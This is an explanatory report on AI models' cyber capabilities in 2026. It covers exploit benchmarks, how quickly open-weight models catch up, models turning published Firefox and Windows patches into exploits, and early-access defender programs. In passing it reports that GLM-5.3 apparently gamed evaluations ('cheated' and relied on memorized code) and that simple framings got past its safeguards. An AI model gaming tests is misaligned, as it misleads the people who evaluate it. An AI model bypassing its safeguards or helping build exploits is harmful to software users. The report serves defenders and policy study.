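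The index mostly measures exploit building, and other evidence on exploit building agrees with it. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites Anthropic's own test on Firefox 147, in which Opus 4.6 produced two fully working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181. Wiblin had said in April that Mythos could break into almost any computer on Earth, but later withdrew the claim. A model may find serious flaws in every major operating system and still be unable to combine enough of them to break in, and iPhones are especially hard to break into.

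Epoch found no benchmark for discovering flaws on which the leading models still had room to improve, so it looked at how many flaws Anthropic's partners published. That number rose sharply after they got Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with that much money spent on running it. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a benchmark that combines finding a flaw, proving it exists and patching it, with 920 flaws from 139 projects.

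### Could cheaper models have found the same flaws?

AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding flaws, argued that small, cheap models could also detect flaws that Anthropic had showcased. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight such models, most of them open-weight, just the relevant piece of code for each flaw. All eight recognized a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was subtler and harder to detect; one model worked out the whole problem, but another classified the code as robust.

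However, picking out the right code is a large part of finding a flaw. FreeBSD has millions of lines, but Fort gave the models one function and explained which data came from the network. Fort acknowledged that the experiment did not test whether the models could search an entire project by themselves.

*Will It Mythos?* (2026), a small test on the personal blog *I've done some things*, tested models on nine flaws that Mythos had already found. Several models could identify each flaw when pointed straight at it. When they knew only which file to examine, the best models to complete the test found about four of the nine. The comparison favors Mythos because it included no flaws that Mythos had missed. Most models also had only one try at each flaw, while nobody outside Anthropic knows how many Mythos needed.

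False alarms are a more serious problem for the small models. After a reader's challenge, Fort gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. A commenter in the discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* noted that they reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. In a project with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, a model that caught all ten but raised a false alarm on two thirds of the rest would produce 6,660 false reports. At an hour each, checking them would take one person more than three years. Freshly repaired code is probably an unusually hard case, but even a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 100 false reports alongside the ten real ones.

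Fort replied that a good system checks the model's reports before anyone sees them, and that this system matters more than the model. Fort later counted three published FreeBSD flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. This is better evidence than the experiment with isolated code, because AISLE had to find its three flaws in the real project. But the count is very small, comes from an interested party, and does not include how much either company spent or what it had yet to publish.

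### What Mythos found in curl

The best-known disappointing result for Mythos came from curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In May 2026 someone with access to the model used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent the report to curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. The report listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed. The curl team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false alarms and the fifth an ordinary bug. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. Earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months.

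SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reported that others in the industry thought the result reflected how secure curl was. That can be only part of the explanation, because curl still had many flaws. Within weeks of the scan, Stenberg's team had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg announced 22 more for October, including one serious enough to bring the release forward. By November the total for 2026 was 81. Some of these may have been in code written after May, but the Mythos scan probably missed many that were already there. Stenberg never used the model himself, and a single scan on an unknown budget cannot show what a longer search would have found.

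Epoch argues that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws may come mostly from judging their severity better and raising fewer false alarms, partly because it can test suspected flaws by building exploits. The May scan partly supports this. Besides the five claimed vulnerabilities, it reported about twenty ordinary bugs, hardly any of which were false alarms.

A later scan of curl found only minor flaws. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects, which does not disclose the model it uses, sent curl's maintainers 45 long reports of claimed vulnerabilities to read through. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 reports described real mistakes with no security consequences, and only four were wrong altogether. The team had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability,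 which somewhat lowered the number confirmed.

### Scores by the autumn of 2026

Among newer models too, the ability to find flaws spread faster than the ability to exploit them. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model from July, was better than its predecessor at finding flaws but substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. In September, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across its cyber tests and was well ahead of Opus 5 on almost all of them.

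OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview's spring scores when it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench. The flaws in that test had been public for some time, and Lee and Brumley had put transcripts of other models' attempts online, so Astra may have seen some of the answers in training. It scored 39.0% on a new version built from flaws of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI at first limited the use of Astra for advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers.

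Astra also scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, but comparing this with the spring results would exaggerate the improvement. Nominally the same model, GPT-5.5, scored 13% in the test by Wang and colleagues and 26% in the figures Machine Heart reported in June, so the testing conditions or the scoring must have changed. The difference between those two scores is larger than the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the original test.

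OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, puts Astra at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. OpenAI says such a model can find zero-days in many well-defended systems and develop new exploits for them largely on its own, if it has suitable tools and access.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an independent evaluation by the security company Irregular, found a more limited ability. Astra scored 100% on short tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but had no success against fully hardened targets. On tasks that test evasion, which matters much more when somebody is watching the network, Astra scored 52% and its predecessor 51%.

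## Measurements of how soon openly released models catch up

To estimate how long open-weight models take to catch up, evaluators give the same tests to an open-weight model and a series of closed models, whose parameters the developers keep private. They then find the earliest closed model with about the same score and count the months between the two releases. If the open-weight model came out in June and the matching closed model in February, the lag is four months.

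Estimates of the lag depend heavily on the tests used. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of benchmarks for all models, because each benchmark suits the models of its own era. A test that has become too easy makes the lag look shorter than it is. On CyberGym, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly more than Claude Mythos 5, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). By Z.ai's own account, however, GLM-5.3 was well behind the American models at exploitation.

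### Four to seven months for GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in July, along with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

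The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each attempted five times. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The higher figure comes from the cyber ranges. On the 32-step company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long plan. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model even at release. AISI has far fewer ranges than short tasks, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence.

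The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The gap was much larger between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek's model for each attempt with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help with tasks the model can already do, but probably not with a step where it always gets stuck.

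CAISI, the American testing center, estimated that GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier in hacking, which agrees with the result on short tasks from AISI, its British counterpart. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's general abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, so Z.ai was closer to the frontier in hacking than in other work. But GLM-5.2 completed only 21.4% of the exploitation steps on ExploitBench, far below the 57.2% completed by Mythos Preview, the level Anthropic had reached in April. The four-month lag was measured against the February models, and AISI said explicitly that its estimate could not predict whether an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview in August.

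### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2. It gave selected security partners access first and published the weights about two weeks later. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the weights came with an MIT license, which lets anyone use and modify them.

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score. Japan's AI Safety Institute also rated GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits at more than twice GLM-5.2's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's 54.4% is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, but CAISI ran its own version of the test, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

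Anthropic compared the models directly in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 56. The difference between their success rates, about 12% and 14%, is small enough to be due to chance.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has defended its decision to restrict Mythos Preview, so it has a reason to show that an unrestricted rival model is dangerous. It has less reason to tell customers that a free model equals one of its own, although by September it had stronger models to sell. CAISI's assessment of September 17, which Fasano and colleagues quote, ranks GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. That supports the claim that GLM-5.3 was a major advance, but not that it equaled Mythos Preview.

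If the Anthropic result is right, restricting Mythos Preview kept that level of exploit building from the general public for about 143 days (4.7 months), from April 7 until the GLM-5.3 weights came out around August 28.

That would have been barely enough time for the fictional Paperbox. Its patch time was 130 days, so under the inequality d + P < C, the researcher would have had to find the flaw within 13 days of April 7 for most users to have the fix in time. If the maintainer had received the report in June, the fix would almost certainly have reached most users too late.

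CAISI's results for the American models, like the ExploitGym scores, come from versions without the outer filters that ordinary customers face. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. GLM-5.3's release therefore mattered most to people without access to a closed model that would carry out such requests.

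### Why Epoch's estimate is longer

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 matches the level closed models had reached on Epoch AI's cyber index 6 to 7 months earlier. Counted back from August, that is January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
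|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several cyber benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Building exploits | Claude Mythos Preview | 4.7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber benchmarks | The frontier of early 2026 | 6–7 months |

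Part of the difference may come from the jump in April. In an invented example, if Opus 4.6 scored 100 on an index, Mythos Preview 120 and GLM-5.3 115, no closed model would have the same score as GLM-5.3. Matching GLM-5.3 to the closed model just below it gives a lag of more than six months, while matching it to the one just above gives less than five. When the frontier moves in large steps, a small difference in ability or method can change the measured lag by two months.

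GLM-5.3 also seems to lag closed models by longer on whole operations than on individual exploits, as GLM-5.2 did in the British tests. Irregular gave it 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, in which it had to choose a route and recover when an approach failed. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that closed models had begun a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

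Irregular also examined how GLM-5.3 found flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs it reviewed, the model had used code it had memorized in training. A model that has memorized the original code can find a planted flaw by comparison, but this would not help it find a flaw already in the original. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so memorization may inflate the scores of both open and closed models, and its effect on the lag between them is unclear.

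The evaluators also disagree on whether open models lag further behind in hacking than in other abilities. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months on its general index since January 2026, shorter than its cyber estimate for GLM-5.3. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. The comparison is rough because Epoch's general figure is an average over several months and the others are for single models. Still, it suggests that general benchmarks are a poor substitute for cyber tests in estimating how long a head start will last.

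Which estimate is most useful to defenders depends on the attack they fear. Browser maintainers should plan around the shorter figure, because anyone with a working exploit can attack their users. A company worried mainly about a long intrusion by an autonomous agent may have more time. But skilled attackers, such as spy agencies, can run the intrusion themselves and use the model only for the exploit, so the longer figure offers little reassurance against them.

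### What helps open-weight models catch up

GLM-5.3 caught up largely through post-training, in which a developer takes a model that has already learned from a huge body of text and trains it for particular work. According to Z.ai's announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, the company kept GLM-5.2's base model and made all of its gains in post-training. Axios reported that Z.ai trained the model on cyber tasks in controlled environments. This kind of training suits hacking well because software can often check whether an attempt succeeded, so the developer can reward successful attempts without having an expert grade each one.

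If Z.ai's account is right, two months of additional training more than doubled the ExploitBench score of a base model that was already public. Other organizations could try the same with the GLM-5.2 weights if they have enough computing power and a good set of practice tasks. An open-weight model's score at release is therefore a lower bound on what people can eventually do with it.

Better software around a model can improve its results without further training. The British institute did not tune its setup for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. For *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) spent more than $100,000 on research, including work on a realistic test environment. GLM-5.3 could then attack each new Firefox release for about $1,000. Other attackers may be able to reuse such preparation once someone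 has paid for it.

A third possible cause is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios, and Z.ai did not respond. This suspicion concerns only one model and does not show how much any copying contributed. If distillation matters a lot, restricting access to a model should lengthen the lag, because rivals cannot collect its outputs to train on. Few people could query Mythos Preview, yet GLM-5.3 came close to it at building exploits within five months. Copying directly from Mythos Preview was therefore probably not essential, though Z.ai could still have learned from weaker models that were open to the public.

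### What could lengthen the lag

Chinese developers have fewer chips than American ones. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Two months before GLM-5.3 came out, Pukar Hamal, head of SecurityPal AI, argued in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacked the advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model. A chip shortage may delay the next base model more than it delays post-training on an existing one. If so, the lag would grow once developers had used up the easy gains from post-training.

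Open-weight developers could also stop publishing their best models, or delay them for longer than the two weeks Z.ai held back GLM-5.3. According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that to their knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The delay was about a tenth of the 143-day gap. If Z.ai had waited three months, the gap would have been about seven months, provided no other developer published an equally good model first.

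That condition is hard to meet, because the least cautious developer able to build a given capability decides when the public gets it. Lawfare argues that efforts to keep dangerous models from bad actors cannot succeed and that governments should concentrate on making systems more secure. The record since April supports that view in the long run, but a few months are still useful to a maintainer who can ship a fix in that time.

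### Models that outsiders cannot test

Measuring from release dates can also make a developer's lead look shorter than it is. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, uses it privately for six months and releases it in July. If an equally good open-weight model appears in November, the usual method gives a lag of four months, although the company had its model ten months before the open-weight one appeared. If the company never releases its model, the evaluators leave it out and compare the open-weight model with a weaker one.

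These estimates may understate the gap because they leave out unreleased models. Axios reported on November 24, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means*, Epoch has said that the true gap on its general index is probably larger than measured because closed laboratories keep their most advanced models out of the comparison. The companies have not published the cyber scores needed to tell how much larger the gap is for hacking. Open-weight developers may also have stronger private models, which would offset some of the difference.

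The private lead and the public lead also benefit different people. A company can search for flaws with an unreleased model, but this helps a hospital only if the company reports the flaws it finds or lets the hospital's suppliers use the model. For those without access, the important date is when an attacker can get a comparable model, and the published estimates come closer to measuring that date.

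The next open-weight model to watch was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On October 30, Ament and colleagues wrote that its weights were due in early November and that early benchmark results suggested it might be better than GLM-5.3 at building exploits. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, is harder to match. If an open-weight model took as long to match Astra as GLM-5.3 took to match Mythos Preview, it would arrive in late January 2027. Epoch's figure of 6 to 7 months for the lag would put it in March or early April.

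## Experiments in turning published fixes into attacks

A defender who uses a better model to find flaws loses part of that advantage with each published fix. Even if only the best model could find a flaw, a weaker model can start from the lines of code that the fix changed and work out why they were dangerous. This is much easier than searching millions of lines for an unknown mistake.

Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that developers at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, have used Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models since February 2026 and have released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. The developers also found signs that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could use the fixes to exploit some of the flaws that stronger models had found.

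Attackers have long studied published fixes to work out how to exploit the flaws, but this used to take rare skill and a lot of time. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. Anyone who patched within a few weeks was therefore fairly safe. Two experiments in 2026 tested whether that is still true.

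### Mythos Preview and 39 patches

Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, began with 18 fixes to the Firefox engine that runs programs inside web pages. They gave each model the code change, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. They removed Mozilla's regression test, a small program that checks whether a fix works and can reveal how to trigger the flaw. The models had no internet access and three attempts at each flaw.

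Claude Mythos Preview crashed the unpatched engine using 14 of the 18 flaws, the first in about 12 minutes. It then turned eight of those crashes into working exploits that read a secret file the engine should not have been able to reach. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight were ready in roughly 12 hours. Mozilla took a median of 19 days to release these fixes after adding them to its public code.

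Claude Opus 4.8, the best of Anthropic's public models, crashed the engine through 11 flaws but exploited only two, even with its safeguards off. That could still be enough for an attacker, who needs to exploit only one of the flaws fixed in a release. If a release fixed ten such flaws and Opus 4.8 had an independent 11% chance of exploiting each, it would exploit at least one about 69% of the time. At Mythos Preview's rate of 44%, the chance would be over 99%.

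The test left out two difficult parts of a real attack. The models did not have to pick out the security fixes from the other changes Mozilla's developers had made. The engine also ran by itself, without the browser's outer sandbox, which a real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape.

The second half of the study covered 21 flaws in the Windows kernel. Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the models compared the compiled programs from before and after each fix, using tools that partly reconstruct the code. Mythos Preview crashed the system through 18 of the flaws within six hours. For eight of them, it built a full exploit that gave a limited account complete control of the machine. Those eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 produced 15 crashes and no full exploits. To use these exploits, an outside attacker would first need another way to get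 a limited account.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those, and a full exploit for one in the "unlikely" group. Administrators who use such ratings to decide which fixes can wait may therefore leave dangerous flaws unpatched.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person with no special expertise can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, but by their own figures the Firefox exploits took longer. In June, that person would also have needed access to Mythos Preview, which few people had.

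### GLM-5.3 and six Firefox releases

By autumn, anyone could download a model that did much of this work. Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 each current version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information public on that version's release date. They told it to look for fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla describes such fixes in its public code as ordinary improvements. GLM-5.3 identified the ones that mattered for security and planned the attack without further help.

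The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between September 17 and October 26. It had up to 48 hours for each attempt, and the fastest success took 12 hours. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, on top of more than $100,000 already spent on Firefox research. No provider's safeguards stopped the work, but the team had described it to the model as a security exercise.

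To attack the most recent Firefox versions, GLM-5.3 needed a second, unpublished flaw in addition to the published fixes. This flaw let it get from limited control of the browser to the visitor's files. KIberblick reports that the model found the flaw again in every attempt. The six successes are therefore not six independent pieces of evidence, because several used this flaw. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27, after Epoch reported it, but nobody knows whether similar attacks still work.

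The second flaw also shows that a defender with a head start can miss flaws that a weaker model later finds. Mozilla had been searching Firefox with frontier models for months, yet a weaker, freely available model repeatedly found a serious flaw that was still unpatched.

Ament and colleagues also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, but these failed. They do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Still, the same model and a similar budget produced very different results on Firefox and Chrome, so the Firefox result may not carry over to other well-protected software.

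### How quickly fixes reach users

Browsers are among the fastest programs to get fixes. Firefox now ships updates every week, and the six versions in Epoch's test stayed current for just under seven days on average. An attacker who started on release day and needed 48 hours to build an exploit would have almost five days to use it before the next release. With two releases a week, the attacker would still have about a day and a half, or three days if the exploit took only 12 hours to build. These figures assume that the next release contains the fix and that everyone installs it at once. But Google (2026) said a Chrome release with 327 security fixes would reach users over the "coming days/weeks". Downloaded fixes also take effect only after the browser restarts, and Android Authority notes that people put this off.

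Windows computers in a well-run company take somewhat longer to patch. According to Xiao and colleagues, a fix sent through Microsoft's Autopatch service typically takes seven days to reach 90% of a company's enrolled devices, and the forced restart comes on day 11.

Organizations as a whole are much slower. Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches looked at flaws that the US government's cybersecurity agency lists as known to be under attack, which should get the quickest response. Organizations had fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). They had partly fixed another 58% and had not fixed 16% at all, as Blizine (2026) reports. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. That median presumably covers only fully fixed flaws, so the typical flaw probably stays open longer.

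AI-built exploits cannot explain this decline, because the data end in October 2025, according to CPO Magazine. In that period, organizations had 50% more critical flaws to patch than the year before. If the extra work slowed them down, the far larger number of fixes in 2026 will probably slow them further. Many of their servers run Linux, and attackers will have plenty of known Linux flaws to choose from. In November, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Cyber model had reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and built 948 working exploits, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

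Hospital equipment, factory controllers and small connected devices take even longer to patch. Many can restart only during fixed maintenance periods, or have to wait for the manufacturer to supply the fix. The TXOne survey found that few operators of industrial equipment patch even monthly. Epoch's researchers are especially worried about router software and phone operating systems, where updates often take weeks or months.

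Faster exploit development affects these systems differently. Suppose an attacker used to need 30 days to build an exploit and now needs two. A browser with a 19-day patch gap used to be safe from that attacker and is now exposed for 17 days. A hospital scanner that gets its fix after 180 days used to be exposed for 150 days and is now exposed for 178. For the scanner, the lower cost of an exploit may matter more than the extra 28 days. At $2,000 per exploit, attackers can afford to target equipment that was once too rare to justify weeks of an expert's time.

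### What it costs to close the gap

Mozilla restricts access to its bug reports until most users have the update, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026). It has also resumed withholding regression tests until release. The two experiments suggest that such partial secrecy does little against strong models, because Mythos Preview succeeded without the tests and the bland descriptions did not stop GLM-5.3. Keeping the changed code private until release would help more, since attackers would have no fix to read before then.

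But outside programmers cannot check a change they cannot see, and other projects that reuse the code may get the fix late. Even a vague leak can defeat the secrecy. Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes an open-source maintainer whose AI agents found an exploit before the public patch, "just by knowing roughly what it was about". Once the update is out, attackers can compare the compiled programs from before and after it, as Mythos Preview did with Windows.

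Shipping fixes faster shortens the time during which secrecy is needed. Google had already cut Chrome's patch gap from 35 days to 15 before it moved to weekly updates, according to BetaNews' *Google is switching to weekly Chrome updates to boost security*. In July 2026 it was testing two security releases a week, as Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026) reports. Mozilla has halved the time between major Firefox versions, which one of its directors called an "experiment", according to TechSpot's *Firefox is switching to a faster release schedule* (2026).

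Faster releases leave less time to catch mistakes. Antipov reports that Bobby Holley, a Mozilla engineer, says browsers still need several days of testing before an update goes out. Mozilla can move much faster in an emergency. After a hacking contest in 2025, it shipped fixes for two exploits within 11 hours, according to its security team's blog, Attack & Defense (2025). That is slightly less time than GLM-5.3's fastest attack took. But Arghire (2026), in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, counts 167 security fixes in Firefox 159, and testing them all is a much bigger job than testing two.

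Automatic updates reduce the delay between a fix's release and its installation. Administrators can have Chrome remind people to restart and eventually force them to, according to Android Enterprise Community. Google also plans to patch Chrome while it is running, which would remove the need for some restarts, Chrome Unboxed reports. The main danger is that a faulty update reaches everyone before anybody notices. Releasing updates gradually limits that damage but leaves the last users exposed for longer. Hospitals and factories are the least likely to accept automatic updates because they have the most to lose from a badly timed restart.

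Mozilla also plans to publish, at different times, fixes for flaws that let an attacker into Firefox's sandbox and fixes for flaws that let an attacker out. The fixes visible at any moment would then supply only half of an attack. As of October 31, Mozilla had not announced a start date. The plan requires several development teams to coordinate their schedules, and it could delay some finished fixes, which Mozilla wants to avoid. It also relies on attackers being unable to find the missing half themselves. GLM-5.3 found the missing half in Epoch's experiment, though fixing that flaw should make the next attempt harder.

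Xiao and colleagues would prefer to reduce the number of flaws in the first place, for example by rewriting important parts of programs in languages such as Rust that prevent common memory mistakes. Google is moving parts of Chrome toward such languages. But rewriting old code is slow and doesn't protect devices that never get updates.

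## Early-access programs: what they found, what was fixed and who was protected first

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview about 143 days before anyone could download a model that built exploits nearly as well. Anthropic has published how many flaws the program found and how many of those maintainers fixed. Nobody searched a similar group of projects with ordinary tools for comparison, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the flaws would have been found without the program.

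### The open-source scan up to May

About 50 partners searched mainly their own software for flaws, while Anthropic scanned open-source projects. On May 22, Anthropic reported that the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four grades. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed.

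The figures for open-source software are much more detailed. Mythos Preview searched over 1,000 projects and reported 23,019 suspected flaws, rating 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, with limited help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real but rated only 1,094 (62.4%) high or critical, so the model had overrated the severity of about three in ten of the real flaws.

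Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 reports and expected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This estimate is reasonable if the 4,450 unchecked reports resemble the checked ones, but nothing indicates that the firms chose which reports to check at random.

By then Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. Most reports were less than 90 days old, and some maintainers may have fixed flaws without announcing it. But some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic says a serious bug took two weeks on average to patch. That average can only cover bugs already patched, so it leaves out the 455 still open.

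### What maintainers had fixed by November

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard covering flaws of every severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to an open-source security mailing list, quoted the dashboard's May figures, which makes a comparison possible.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
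| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number still unpatched tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those 164 days, the number of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and the number of patched flaws by about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if they received no new reports.

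How recently the flaws were reported no longer explains much of the gap between reports and patches. The 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported by May were all well past the 90-day deadline by November. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, about 60% would still have been open.

The real backlog is probably smaller than it looks. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, and some of those may be false alarms. Maintainers may also decide that some real bugs are not worth fixing. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that November's report totals were lower than October's because many findings had turned out to be duplicates. Maintainers had therefore received more reports than the dashboard now counts.

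By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% as real, but that figure includes duplicates and bugs that nobody is likely to fix. Maintainers can be much stricter, as the curl team was with its November reports. On the dashboard, "patched" means the project has released a fix, not that users have installed it.

VulnCheck, a security company that examined Anthropic's records, found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. These cases are the closest thing to a comparison group, because they show that other people were finding some of the same flaws. The true number is probably higher, since VulnCheck could check only findings with public details.

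Companies that fix their own code can move much faster than open-source maintainers. In May, Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security, its scanning product, had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November, though many of the customers' flaws may have been minor. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies repairing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and private coordination.

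### OpenAI, Google and Z.ai

OpenAI runs Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits to spare maintainers some of this work. Trail of Bits experts check the findings and help write and test patches before maintainers review them. More than 30 projects had signed up by June, including curl and Python, according to ITPro. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page now shows 65 projects and 1,885 issues. The program has produced 661 patches, and maintainers have accepted 458 of them.

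In OpenAI's program, 24% of the issues had an accepted fix, compared with a patch for 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported and under 2% of those it suspected. Including a tested patch with a report very likely helps. But the projects in OpenAI's program had agreed to take part, so they may have had more time for security work than the average project Anthropic scanned.

Patch the Planet belongs to Daybreak, OpenAI's wider program for defenders. The main programs differ in whom they admit and who pays.

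| Program | Who qualifies | What they may do | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing (Anthropic, from April) | About 50 organizations, then about 200 | Find and fix flaws with Mythos Preview | Anthropic at first, with up to $100 million in credits |
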